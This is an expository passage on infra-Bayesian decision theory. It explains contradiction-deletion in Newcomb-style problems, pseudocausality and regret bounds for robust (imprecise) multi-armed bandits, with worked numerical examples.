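*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* develops this approach in general, using belief functions, which assign a set to every policy. If the agent faces several possible environments, each of which may respond differently to its policy, the belief function built from them leads to the same choice as maximin over the environments. The proof requires that changes to the agent's behaviour in the far future have little effect on the present. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, this condition allows Omega to fill the box if it predicts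 that the agent will take B alone for the next 100 rounds. It rules out an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will take B alone forever, because then a change of policy a million rounds later could empty the box today. The condition also guarantees that a best policy exists.

However, most models that a learning agent might use don't take a policy as input. They give the probability of the next observation based on the history and the latest action. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a related problem. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about agents that learn a value for each action. When the environment responds to an agent's policy, such an agent can't settle on a policy if other actions seem better in the environment that policy creates, even if the policy is the best one.

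In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Alexander Appel (Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy found a way to keep models of the usual kind. The adversary in a maximin calculation sees the agent's policy before it picks an environment. The policy can therefore influence the environment through the adversary's choice, if something makes the adversary choose the environment that matches the policy.

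### Deleting contradictions

In the current version of infra-Bayesianism, the agent is completely uncertain about which policy Omega has predicted, and it deletes any history in which its own action contradicts the prediction.

1. The adversary picks any policy as Omega's prediction.
2. Chance produces observations with the probabilities they would have if the prediction were correct.
3. If the agent's action differs from the predicted action in the situation it has reached, the probability of that history becomes zero. No other history gains the lost probability.
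4. The agent multiplies the probability of each remaining history by its loss and adds up the results.

The agent then chooses the policy whose highest total loss, over all predictions, is lowest. This is the maximin rule stated in losses. Losses here run from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, so that deleted probability adds nothing to the total. With rewards from 0 to 1, the agent would have to add a reward of 1 for every deleted history.

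After a deletion, the probabilities add up to less than 1. A list of non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1 is called a contribution, and the difference between their sum and 1 represents the probability of a logical contradiction. A set of contributions replaces the credal set. It is closed and convex, and whenever it contains a contribution it also contains every smaller one. The smaller ones never change the worst case, because lowering a probability cannot raise the loss. Such a set is like a credal set with degrees of membership. A distribution belongs to degree 0.7 if the set contains the distribution multiplied by 0.7, but not by any larger number.

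In Newcomb's problem, let the loss be 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and 1 for receiving $1,000.

| Agent's policy | Omega predicts "B alone" | Omega predicts "both" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 |
| Take both | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |

The agent takes only box B. Both contradictions have a loss of 0, so the adversary gains nothing from a false prediction. If the agent takes both boxes, the adversary's best option is to predict this correctly and leave B empty. If contradictions had a loss of 1, the worst case would be 1 for either policy, because the adversary could always predict the opposite of what the agent does.

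A contradiction never adds to the loss, but the adversary may still accept a small chance of one if the loss in the remaining histories is high enough, and this matters in harder problems.

The method also requires the agent's policy to be deterministic. Suppose both actions lead to a loss of 1 whatever Omega does. An agent that tossed a private coin would contradict either prediction half the time, so its calculated loss would be 0.5, although its real loss would be 1. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore treat any random number generator as part of the environment. The agent's action is to consult the device, and the model can allow for the device being biased or readable by others. The agent can still gain by tossing a coin in secret, but the designer has to state how secret the coin is.

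### The earlier Nirvana trick

Diffractor and Vanessa first achieved the same effect with an imaginary outcome called Nirvana. For every policy, they included an environment with that policy built in as the prediction. If the agent contradicts the prediction, it goes to Nirvana and receives an extremely high reward. The adversary minimizes the agent's reward, so it picks the environment whose prediction matches the agent's actual policy.

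Nirvana, the agent's reward when a prediction is exposed as false, has two proposed versions. One is an infinite reward, and the other is the maximum ordinary reward forever afterwards. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* uses the infinite version because it deters the adversary from any false prediction that has even a tiny chance of exposure. With the finite version, the adversary may risk a false prediction if exposure is very unlikely or far in the future. But infinite rewards complicate the mathematics. For example, negative probabilities are convenient in intermediate steps, but the theory has to exclude negative probabilities of Nirvana because they would give a value of minus infinity.

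Deleting probability is equivalent to the finite version, because neither a deleted history nor a history in which the agent receives the maximum reward forever has any loss, now or in any later episode. The newer version leaves out the imaginary outcome.

### Blackmail and a mugging

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's action always reveals whether the prediction was right. In the next two problems, the agent acts only if it receives a letter or a request, so a false prediction may go unnoticed.

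In the XOR blackmail problem, a house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 in only two cases: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. An owner who would pay therefore gets the letter whenever there are no termites, which is 99 per cent of the time, while one who would refuse gets it only when there are termites. Neither policy affects the chance of termites, so paying costs an extra $990 on average.

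In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, paying is worth $4,950 on average, and refusing is worth nothing.

The losses in the first problem are 0 for no cost, 0.001 for paying $1,000 and 1 for the termite damage. In the second, they are 0 for gaining $10,000, about 0.990 for no change and 1 for losing $100.

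| Problem | Agent's policy | Payment predicted | Refusal predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | Pay | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The agent refuses the blackmailer and pays Omega, which is the best policy in each case. Suppose the agent plans to refuse the blackmailer, who has predicted payment. With probability 0.99 there are no termites, so the letter arrives, the agent refuses, and the history is deleted because the refusal contradicts the prediction. With probability 0.01 there are termites and no letter. That history survives with a loss of 1, so the total probability-weighted loss is 0.01, which is no worse than if the blackmailer had correctly predicted refusal.

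In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays has a loss of 0.5 if the adversary correctly predicts payment, all of it from heads. A false prediction of refusal is almost as bad for the agent, with a loss of 0.495. After tails, the agent receives nothing, which contributes 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495. After heads, the agent pays and shows that the prediction was wrong, which deletes that half of the probability, so heads adds no loss.

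An evidential decision theorist pays the blackmailer because, once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that the house has no termites. A causal decision theorist refuses because paying cannot remove termites. Both refuse to pay Omega, because the coin has already landed heads and paying brings nothing in return. The infra-Bayesian agent pays Omega even after seeing heads, because the offset in its update still includes what the same policy would have earned after tails.

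### A false prediction that the agent cannot expose

The method fails when a false prediction prevents the situation that would show it was false. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and Omega puts $1,000,000 in box B only if it predicts that the agent would take B alone on seeing it full. A policy must now specify what the agent does when B is full and when it is empty. The losses are 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing.

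| If B is empty | If B is full | Loss with a correct prediction | Worst case over all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | Take B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Take B alone | Take both | 1 | 1 |
| Take both | Take B alone | 0 | 0.999 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The policy in the third row earns $1,000,000 in reality, but the adversary can predict that the agent would always take both boxes. Omega then leaves B empty, and the agent takes both, as predicted. The prediction is wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never sees a full box, so nothing it does contradicts the prediction. The agent therefore expects to find B empty under either of the policies in the last two rows. Their worst cases are the same, so it has no reason to prefer the one that earns $1,000,000 to the one that earns $1,000.

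Transparency alone doesn't cause the failure. Suppose Omega instead leaves B empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B empty. The best policy is to take B alone if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Omega then fills B, and the agent gets $1,001,000. If the adversary falsely predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B empty, the agent sees an empty B and takes it alone, showing that the prediction was wrong. This policy's worst-case loss is 0, so the infra-Bayesian agent chooses it.

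*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* explains the difference. A perfect predictor causes no trouble when the agent must be willing to make a bad situation worse in order to prevent it, such as by taking only B when it is empty and giving up the last $1,000. Trouble arises when the agent must be willing to accept less in a good situation in order to reach it, such as by leaving $1,000 behind next to a full box, because a false prediction then keeps the agent out of the good situation.

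### Pseudocausality

The agent can handle problems that meet a condition called pseudocausality, but may not be able to handle others. A problem is pseudocausal if it has a best policy, π*, with the following property. Any other policy π is also a best policy if it differs from π* only in situations that cannot arise when Omega correctly predicts π.

The full-box version of transparent Newcomb fails this test. An agent that always takes both boxes only ever sees an empty B. The policy in the third row of the table would also take both on seeing an empty B, yet it is a best policy and always taking both is not. Comparing the policy in the first row, the only other best one, with the policy in the second row shows the same failure. Newcomb's original problem, XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging and the empty-box version all pass.

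The original definition in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* does not depend on losses. It requires that if one policy can lead to a distribution over histories, and a second policy would have acted the same way in all of them, then the second policy can lead to that distribution too. The empty-box version fails this stricter test, although the agent handles it perfectly.

The main theorem concerns an agent that faces the same problem in many episodes. The agent discounts later episodes, so each counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the problem is pseudocausal, the agent's lowest worst-case loss approaches the loss of the best policy under correct prediction as γ approaches 1. Any series of policies that becomes optimal by the agent's own calculation also becomes optimal in the real problem.

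The adversary can always choose a correct prediction, so the worst-case loss of any policy is at least its true loss. Now suppose the agent follows π* in every episode. In a pseudocausal problem, any false prediction that raises the loss of π* also has some chance of leading to a contradiction. There are finitely many predictions, so some number α below 1 bounds the share of probability that remains after each episode with such a prediction. After m of these episodes, at most αᵐ of the probability remains, and the total loss is at most αᵐ. If m is large, almost no probability remains, and if m is small, the false predictions affect only a few episodes out of many. In both cases, the adversary can barely raise the average loss.

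### Noise and repetition

Adding a little noise makes the full-box version pseudocausal. Suppose Omega still fills B with probability ε when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B full. The agent can now receive $1,001,000, so the losses become 0 for that amount, 0.001 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. A false prediction that the agent would always take both boxes now has probability ε of being exposed, because the agent may see that B is full and take only that box.

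That isn't enough in a single episode. When ε is 0.01, the false prediction leaves B empty 99 per cent of the time, so the loss is 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989. Always taking both has the same worst-case loss, so the policies still tie. In repeated episodes, a false prediction has to survive every time. The table shows the worst-case average loss per episode.

| Episodes | Take both if B is empty, B alone if it is full | Always take both |
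|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 10 | 0.903 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.989 |

Over 1,000 episodes, the adversary's best strategy is to make about 98 false predictions and then predict correctly. By then only 37 per cent of the probability is left, and further false predictions would remove more loss than they added. Over 100,000 episodes, the adversary's best strategy is to make no false predictions, and the agent's worst case equals its true loss.

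Taking only B when it is full has the advantage from the second episode onwards, but the guarantee improves slowly if noise is rare. Once the number of episodes, N, is at least 1/ε, the worst-case loss is roughly 0.37/(εN), until it nears the true loss. If ε is one in a million, it takes ten million episodes to bring the worst-case loss down to 0.037. The theorem therefore gives little assurance to an agent that meets a nearly perfect predictor only once, with a great deal at stake.

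Noise can also come from the agent. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* describes an arrangement in which the agent occasionally does the opposite of what it intends, and Omega foresees this and fills or empties B accordingly. The agent then sometimes sees a full B even when Omega has wrongly predicted that it intends to take both. Another approach treats a contradiction as possible even when its probability is zero, as if it had an infinitely small chance. With an infinite reward for contradictions, this is enough to deter the adversary.

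Oddly, adding the same amount to every loss can change this agent's choice, because the amount is not added to deleted histories. This never happens with an agent that minimises ordinary expected loss. In a single episode of the noisy problem, taking B alone when it is full ties with always taking both. If 1 is added to every loss, the worst case is 1.979 for the first policy and 1.989 for the second, so the agent now chooses the first, which is the better policy.

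If the added constant grew without limit, even the smallest chance of a contradiction would eventually rule out a false prediction, as it does when Nirvana has an infinite reward. But in the limit, the agent's choice would depend on whether a probability was zero or merely tiny. An agent that estimates probabilities from experience can never tell which, so it could not learn reliably.

One can also argue that an agent shouldn't have to succeed in the noiseless full-box version. An agent that expects B to be empty has a model in which a full B is impossible. If it sees a full B, it ought to discard that model, so it can't use the model to choose its next action. This is a good reason not to worry much about failure against perfect predictors, which an agent could never confirm it had met. It doesn't excuse failure against a predictor that errs very rarely, because the agent's model then allows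 for a full B and the agent fails only because it has too few episodes.

### Whether this is evidential decision theory in another form

Critics can easily object that deleting contradictions seems a roundabout way to handle Newcomb's problem. An evidential decision theorist who gives no probability to a mistake by Omega also ignores the two impossible combinations, compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes B alone. One critic of the Nirvana trick asked why anyone would give the impossible cases an infinite value and then ignore them, instead of simply crossing them out.

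For Newcomb's problem, the objection is correct. The two methods make the same comparison, and both results depend entirely on the assumption that Omega is never wrong. But two theories can agree on one problem and still be different. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, point out that cohesive decision theory and functional decision theory (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017, *Functional Decision Theory*) also agree with evidential decision theory on this problem. Isaacs and Levinstein accept the philosopher David Lewis's charge that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news", but deny that Newcomb's problem proves it.

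The methods differ more clearly in XOR blackmail. When the letter arrives, an evidential decision theorist conditions on it and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Refusing then has a loss of 1, because refusing after getting the letter implies that the house has termites, while paying has a loss of 0.001. The infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies without rescaling the probabilities separately for each one. A policy of refusing has a loss of 1 when the letter arrives, but under that policy the letter arrives with a probability of only 0.01.

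However, this difference comes from choosing a policy in advance, the central idea of updateless decision theory, rather than from using a set. An evidential decision theorist who chose a whole policy before any letter could arrive would also compare 0.01 with 0.01099 and refuse. Choosing before the coin landed would likewise lead the same reasoner to agree to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging.

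Deleting contradictions has a distinct effect when an evidential decision theorist would need beliefs about its own behaviour. Suppose Omega tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers three buttons. Button C pays $3. Buttons A and B each pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button after the other result, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to press A whatever the result, or B whatever the result. But if an evidential decision theorist considers all nine policies equally likely, pressing A after heads is worth only a third of $4, so it presses C. If it is nearly sure that it always presses C, it has even less reason to press A or B.

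The infra-Bayesian agent needs no probabilities for its own policies. Let the loss be 0 for $4, 0.25 for $3 and 1 for nothing. In a single episode, always pressing A has a worst-case loss of 0.5, because the adversary can predict A after heads and B after tails, and only tails exposes the mistake. The agent therefore also presses C, which has a loss of 0.25. Over three episodes, the worst case for always pressing A falls to 0.167 an episode, so the agent switches to that policy, which is the best one. Evidential decision theory has a further problem with beliefs about behaviour, because it gives no answer when the agent must condition on an event it gives probability zero, such as box B being full in the noiseless transparent problem.

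The two approaches also differ when the agent doesn't know how accurate the predictor is. Suppose that in Newcomb's original problem, Omega's probability of being right is somewhere between 0.3 and 1, whichever choice the agent makes. In the worst case, taking B alone is worth $300,000 (if Omega is right 30 per cent of the time) and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 (if Omega is always right). A maximin agent therefore takes B alone, and would do so for any lower limit above 0.001. An evidential decision theorist has to use a single figure for Omega's accuracy, and takes B alone only if that figure exceeds 0.5005.

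Here, using a set does affect the agent's decision, though not always for the better. If Omega's accuracy is really 0.3, the agent earns an average of $300,000 by taking B alone and would have earned an average of $701,000 by taking both.

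## Learning while an adversary responds

The agents in earlier sections knew their credal set and had to choose well given that set. An agent in an unfamiliar environment must also learn which credal set describes that environment, while an opponent may be reacting to its choices. The simplest such problem is a bandit, in which the agent chooses among the same actions every round, sees an outcome and collects a reward.

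*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) combines bandits with credal sets, a setting that later papers call a robust bandit. The agent knows a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every action. One hypothesis is true, but the agent doesn't know which. Each round has four steps.

1. The agent picks an action.
2. The adversary, who may have watched every earlier round, picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that action.
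3. Chance draws an outcome from that distribution, and the agent sees it.
4. The agent receives a reward, which is a known function of the action and the outcome.

The value of a hypothesis is the highest lower expectation that any action has under it. After T rounds, the agent's regret is T times the value of the true hypothesis, minus the agent's expected total reward. An agent with low regret therefore earns almost as much as a maximin agent could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. (The minimax regret rule, by contrast, compares the options in a single choice.)

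### Two relays

Suppose an agent sends one message a day through relay A or relay B. It earns 1 if the message arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Someone can interfere with both relays, within limits that depend on which of two hypotheses is true.

| | Chance of delivery by A | Chance of delivery by B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.6, from A |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5, from B |

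A sensible agent starts with A, because hypothesis 1 has the higher value. It stays with A unless the share of messages delivered falls too far below 0.6 for chance to explain, and then it switches to B for good. This is optimism in the face of uncertainty, a common principle in bandit theory. The agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis still consistent with the evidence, so it either gets what that hypothesis guarantees or learns that the hypothesis is false.

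Suppose hypothesis 2 is true, but the interferer is idle and A delivers with probability 0.7. In each round where the agent uses A, its expected reward is 0.7 and the benchmark is 0.5, so its regret for that round is −0.2. If this continues, the agent never learns which hypothesis is true, but it loses nothing as a result.

If the interferer is hostile, the agent can switch away from A when the share of messages delivered after n messages falls below 0.6 − √(ln T/n). With T = 10,000 rounds, the chance that the agent ever switches by mistake is at most 1 in 10,000 if hypothesis 1 is true. If hypothesis 2 is true, the interferer could cut A's deliveries to 20 per cent, but the agent would switch after about 58 messages, with a regret of about 17. The interferer does slightly more harm by letting 40 per cent through, because the agent then takes about 230 messages to switch and its regret is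 about 23.

The regret is this small because the two values, 0.6 and 0.5, are well apart. If they were almost equal, the interferer could hold deliveries about 0.03 below the benchmark for all 10,000 rounds without giving the agent enough evidence to switch. The total regret would then be about 300 and would grow roughly as the square root of T. The regret per round would still become negligible as T grows, and this rate is the target in most of the results below.

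### Maximin and hindsight benchmarks

Most work on adversarial bandits uses a more demanding benchmark, the total reward that the best single action would have earned in hindsight. Suppose hypothesis 2 is true and the agent always uses B, which delivers with probability 0.5, while A would have delivered with probability 0.7 in each of 100 rounds. The agent has no regret against the maximin benchmark but a hindsight regret of 20.

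Hindsight regret is never lower than maximin regret, because the action with the best guarantee would have earned at least that guarantee in every round. Standard algorithms for adversarial bandits keep hindsight regret to about √(KT) over T rounds with K actions, whatever the adversary does, so a learner with few actions can do well by both measures.

The hindsight benchmark is harder to interpret when the adversary reacts, because hindsight regret evaluates a different action in each round separately, leaving the earlier rounds unchanged. Suppose the interferer lets A deliver with probability 0.7 just after the agent has used B, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. An agent that always uses B appears to lose 0.2 a round by not using A, but if it had always used A, it would have earned only 0.2 a round after the first.

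In tasks with many steps, low hindsight regret can also take too long to achieve. For example, suppose an agent must press one of two buttons at each of 20 steps in an episode. It receives a reward of 1 at the end if it has entered a secret sequence, and it gets no other feedback. The best policy in hindsight enters the right sequence every time, but there are 2²⁰ possible sequences, so an agent needs about half a million episodes on average to find the right one. Each extra step doubles the number of possible sequences. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a theorem in which hindsight regret grows exponentially with the length of the task.

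The maximin benchmark avoids this difficulty because it is a weaker standard. If the agent's only hypothesis is that the final payment lies between 0 and 1, that hypothesis has value 0, and the agent has no regret even if it never opens the lock. Low maximin regret is therefore useful only if the hypotheses are specific enough about the environment to have high values.

Kosoy argues for the weaker benchmark on the grounds that it lets an agent learn where other methods don't apply. In one example, an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights each day. Two roads lead from a residential area, one to a beach and one to a cinema, and a third road crosses both. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are steady but unknown. How the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights. A hypothesis specifies the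 two averages but not how the trips divide.

An ordinary bandit algorithm would assume that each setting of the lights produces a fixed distribution of traffic. Adversarial bandit algorithms drop that assumption, but with infinitely many settings they require the reward to depend regularly on the setting, for example linearly. Drivers may break this regularity by abruptly changing their destination when a red light exceeds a certain length. In a robust bandit, only the credal set has to depend regularly on the setting. The algorithm can then learn the two averages and find the timings with the best guarantee. For example, it can give both junctions the same timings, so that the division of leisure trips no longer affects the total waiting time.

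Kosoy acknowledges that the argument assumes the city is content with the timings that do best in the worst case. A city that wanted to exploit every pattern in its drivers' behaviour would need hypotheses that describe those patterns.

### The first learner

Kosoy's algorithm applies the optimism of the relay example to infinite classes of hypotheses. It keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence and repeats the best action for the one with the highest value until the average outcome rules out much of the set, then chooses again from those that remain. Kosoy proved that the algorithm's regret grows roughly as the square root of T when each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. No learner can do much better in general, because these problems include ordinary linear bandits, for which the same rate is a known lower bound.

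Regret can be logarithmic in T if there is a gap between hypotheses. There is a gap if, whenever an optimistic hypothesis recommends an action that is poor under the true one, the two predict clearly different average outcomes for it.

The bound also depends on the angle at which the equations cut the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose outcomes are points in a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis confines the average outcome to a horizontal line. At a height of 0.5, the line leaves the disc 0.87 from the disc's vertical centre line, and an error of 0.01 in the height changes that distance by 0.006. At a height of 0.98, where the line is almost tangent, the same error changes the distance by 0.06. The adversary's most damaging choice is often at such an exit point, so the agent must learn the height much more precisely when the line is nearly tangent.

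Kosoy showed that this dependence is unavoidable and that inequalities are harder to learn than equations. In one family of problems, the credal sets come arbitrarily close to half-spaces, which are sets defined by a single linear inequality. With actions in 21 dimensions, every learner's regret on these problems grows at least as fast as T^0.9. This is a limitation because people often know a bound on a quantity rather than an equation for it. The relay example also uses inequalities, but it is easy because it has only two actions.

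### The decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory from linear problems to robust decision problems in general. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced to measure how hard an ordinary decision problem is to learn. Poor choices can be worthwhile if the learner gains information from them, so the coefficient measures the regret that remains under hypotheses that the learner's actions would not distinguish from its current estimate.

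The coefficient depends on the agent's current estimate of what each action does and on a small number ε. Each way of randomising between actions determines a set of hypotheses, those whose squared Hellinger distance from the estimate, averaged over the actions the agent takes, is at most ε². Some hypothesis in this set has the largest gap between its value and the reward the agent expects according to its estimate. The coefficient is the smallest that the agent can make this largest gap by choosing its probabilities. The squared Hellinger distance between distributions P and Q is 1 minus the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) over all outcomes x.

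Suppose the agent estimates that relay A delivers with probability 0.45 and B with probability 0.5. Hypothesis 2 allows both figures. Hypothesis 1 allows the figure for B but puts A at 0.6 or more. An agent that used only B could never rule out hypothesis 1, and would fall short by 0.1 a round if that hypothesis were true. The squared distance between 0.45 and 0.6 is about 0.011, so if ε² is 0.001, the agent has to use A about 9 per cent of the time to tell the hypotheses apart. If hypothesis 2 is true, the agent loses about 0.004 a round by doing this, and that loss is the coefficient.

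If the estimate for A were 0.65, both hypotheses would allow it. The agent could not tell them apart, but it could always use A and expect more than either value. Unlike the original, the robust version measures how far the estimate lies outside a hypothesis's credal set, so a hypothesis with a wide set can fit many estimates perfectly. Appel and Kosoy also soften the cutoff, so that a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts at half weight.

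They proved that regret is at most 2T times the softened coefficient, plus terms for estimation error. If the estimates are good and the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, regret grows roughly as √T. If it shrinks in proportion to √ε, the upper bound is about T^(3/4) but the lower bound is only about √T, so the exact rate remains open. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no learner can keep its regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

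The estimates come from an imaginary prediction market in which every hypothesis has a bettor. The bettor for a true hypothesis makes money whenever the market's predictions fall outside that hypothesis's credal sets. No bettor can win more than all the money in the market, so the total error is limited. Another bettor always bets that rewards will be lower than the market predicts. Without this bettor, the market might keep predicting a reward of 0.9 for an action whose reward is always 0.8, because a true hypothesis that guarantees only 0.7 is consistent with both figures.

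For linear robust bandits, the new regret bound grows linearly with the dimension of the hypothesis class, whereas Kosoy's grew with its square. Appel and Kosoy also studied episodic tasks with S states, A actions and H steps, where the adversary influences every state transition. Their regret bound over T episodes is about H√(S³AT), compared with about H²(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3) for the best earlier bound. They attribute one of the earlier bound's two factors of H to a different assumption about the size of rewards.

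The new bound becomes smaller than the earlier one only when T exceeds S⁷A, ignoring that extra H, constants and logarithms. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40 million episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether an efficient one can achieve a similar rate in episodic tasks.

### Growing an ellipsoid

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first algorithm proven to learn a class of linear robust bandits in polynomial time with regret of about √T over T rounds. In this class, the possible actions form a ball, as do the possible outcomes. The reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the average outcome to the action. The paper first presents a simpler algorithm with higher regret, T^(2/3).

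In a small example, the action x is a number from −1 to 1, and the outcome is a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1. The true hypothesis is that y₁ averages half of x, while the adversary may choose y₂ freely within the disc. The reward is y₁ + y₂/2. If x is 1, then y₁ averages 0.5 and the adversary can lower y₂ to about −0.87, so the expected reward is about 0.07. Every other action guarantees less, so the benchmark is about 0.07.

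The algorithm records each action and outcome as a single point (1, x, y₁, y₂). The leading 1 lets one flat surface through the origin represent the hypothesis. The true averages always lie on that surface, and the agent must learn as much of the surface as it needs. The agent works in blocks of n rounds and keeps an ellipsoid around the directions it has seen so far. The ellipsoid starts as a tiny ball.

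1. For each action, the agent finds the outcomes that would place the combined point inside the ellipsoid. It treats these as the possible averages.
2. If some action has no possible averages, the agent picks that action in order to learn about it. Otherwise, it picks the action whose worst possible average gives the highest reward.
3. It repeats the action for n rounds and averages the outcomes.
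4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the agent stretches the ellipsoid to include it. If not, it leaves the ellipsoid alone.
5. It starts the next block at step 1.

Suppose the agent first tries 1 and −1, and the average outcomes are (0.5, 0.3) and (−0.5, 0.3). The stretched ellipsoid now contains a possible average for every action in between, because those points are mixtures of the two averages the agent has seen. The action x = 1 looks best, with a reward of 0.65, so the agent repeats it. If the adversary leaves y₂ at 0.3, the agent keeps earning far more than the benchmark. If the adversary lowers y₂ to −0.8, the new average falls outside the ellipsoid, and the agent stretches the ellipsoid again. The worst reward for x = 1 is now 0.1, still higher than the worst for any other action. The agent may never learn that y₂ could fall to −0.87, but it loses nothing unless the adversary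 lowers y₂ that far.

The ellipsoid mostly contains outcomes like those the adversary has already produced, so the agent's estimates of the worst case are optimistic, apart from noise. If a block leaves the ellipsoid unchanged, its outcomes were consistent with the estimate. The average of n random outcomes is off by about 1/√n, so the block's regret is at most about √n. A block that stretches the ellipsoid may have regret as large as n, but it also increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed factor. Because outcomes are bounded, this can happen only about log n times.

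Total regret is therefore about n log n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is near T^(2/3). For a million rounds, each block lasts 10,000 rounds and regret is roughly 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The square-root rate would give 1,000.

The faster algorithm adds a penalty to the reward of outcomes far outside the ellipsoid, then picks the action with the highest worst-case total over all outcomes in the ball. After each round it checks the average so far and ends the block as soon as that average gives strong enough evidence that the ellipsoid is too small, so it loses only a few rounds to a glaring error. Kosoy and Pathak report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T when they gave it their accumulated notes.

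### Where computation becomes hard

Both algorithms must find the action with the best worst case, which means computing a maximum over actions of a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to rewrite the minimum as a maximum over some extra variables, which leaves a single maximisation. The resulting problem has a quadratic objective and at most nine quadratic constraints, regardless of its dimension. A known method solves such problems to high accuracy in polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed.

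The shape of the two sets turns out to be crucial.

| Actions | Outcomes | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | Yes |
| Polytope | Ball | No, unless NP-hard problems are easy |
| Ball | Simplex | No, unless NP-hard problems are easy |

A polytope is a shape with flat faces, such as a cube, and a simplex is the simplest kind, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. A simplex of actions is easy to handle because the agent only needs to consider its few corners, whereas a cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners.

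The proof for cubes uses the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. This problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for many other problems that seem to have none. Each coordinate of the action stands for a point in the network, and its value, 1 or −1, assigns that point to a group. The outcome has one coordinate for each link and one for the reward. The hypothesis sets each link's coordinate in proportion to the difference between the values at the link's two ends, and it leaves the reward free. Because outcomes lie in a ball, larger differences leave the adversary less room to lower the reward. The action with the best guarantee therefore gives the best division of the network.

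In this example, the agent can't efficiently find the best action even if it knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak prove similar results for a simplex of outcomes, and for equations in which the action also changes the coefficients of the outcome. They also construct a problem in which finding the best action is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning is hard. In that problem, the adversary shows the agent the same network every round, and an agent with low regret would have to find a large group of points that are all joined to one another.

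The NP-hardness result for a simplex of outcomes matters most in practice, because a simplex is the natural way to represent probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. Adversarial bandit algorithms can still learn efficiently when there are only a few actions. The result also doesn't show that typical problems are hard, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases in a class.

### Profiting from a harmless environment

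Soares complains that a maximin agent must play defensively forever, and low regret partly answers this complaint. Several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, and the regret bound holds for each of them, including the one with the highest value. Appel and Kosoy point out that the learner's average reward will therefore be close to or above that value.

Suppose nobody interferes with the relays, and A delivers with probability 0.65 and B with probability 0.7. These probabilities fit both hypotheses in the table, so the agent must eventually earn at least about 0.6 a round, not just 0.5. It may still use A forever and never discover that B is better, because neither hypothesis guarantees more than 0.6. If the designer adds a third hypothesis, that B always delivers with probability 0.7 or more, a low-regret learner must earn about 0.7.

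The agent thus benefits from a harmless environment only to the extent that some hypothesis in its class describes what makes it harmless. Adding hypotheses slows learning, but for a finite class the error bound for Appel and Kosoy's market grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. A designer can therefore include many optimistic hypotheses alongside the cautious ones, but the market then needs more computation.

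### What the guarantees assume

All these bounds assume that the class contains at least one true hypothesis. This is much weaker than the usual realizability assumption, because a true hypothesis can be a partial description. Kosoy and Pathak give the example of Alice and Bob, who play a game repeatedly while each tries to learn the other's strategy. If each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class, a strategy that learns well against the whole class may not belong to it. At least one player can then be wrong about the other. Even if Alice cannot describe how Bob learns, she may still be able to state something true about him, such as a minimum rate at which he cooperates.

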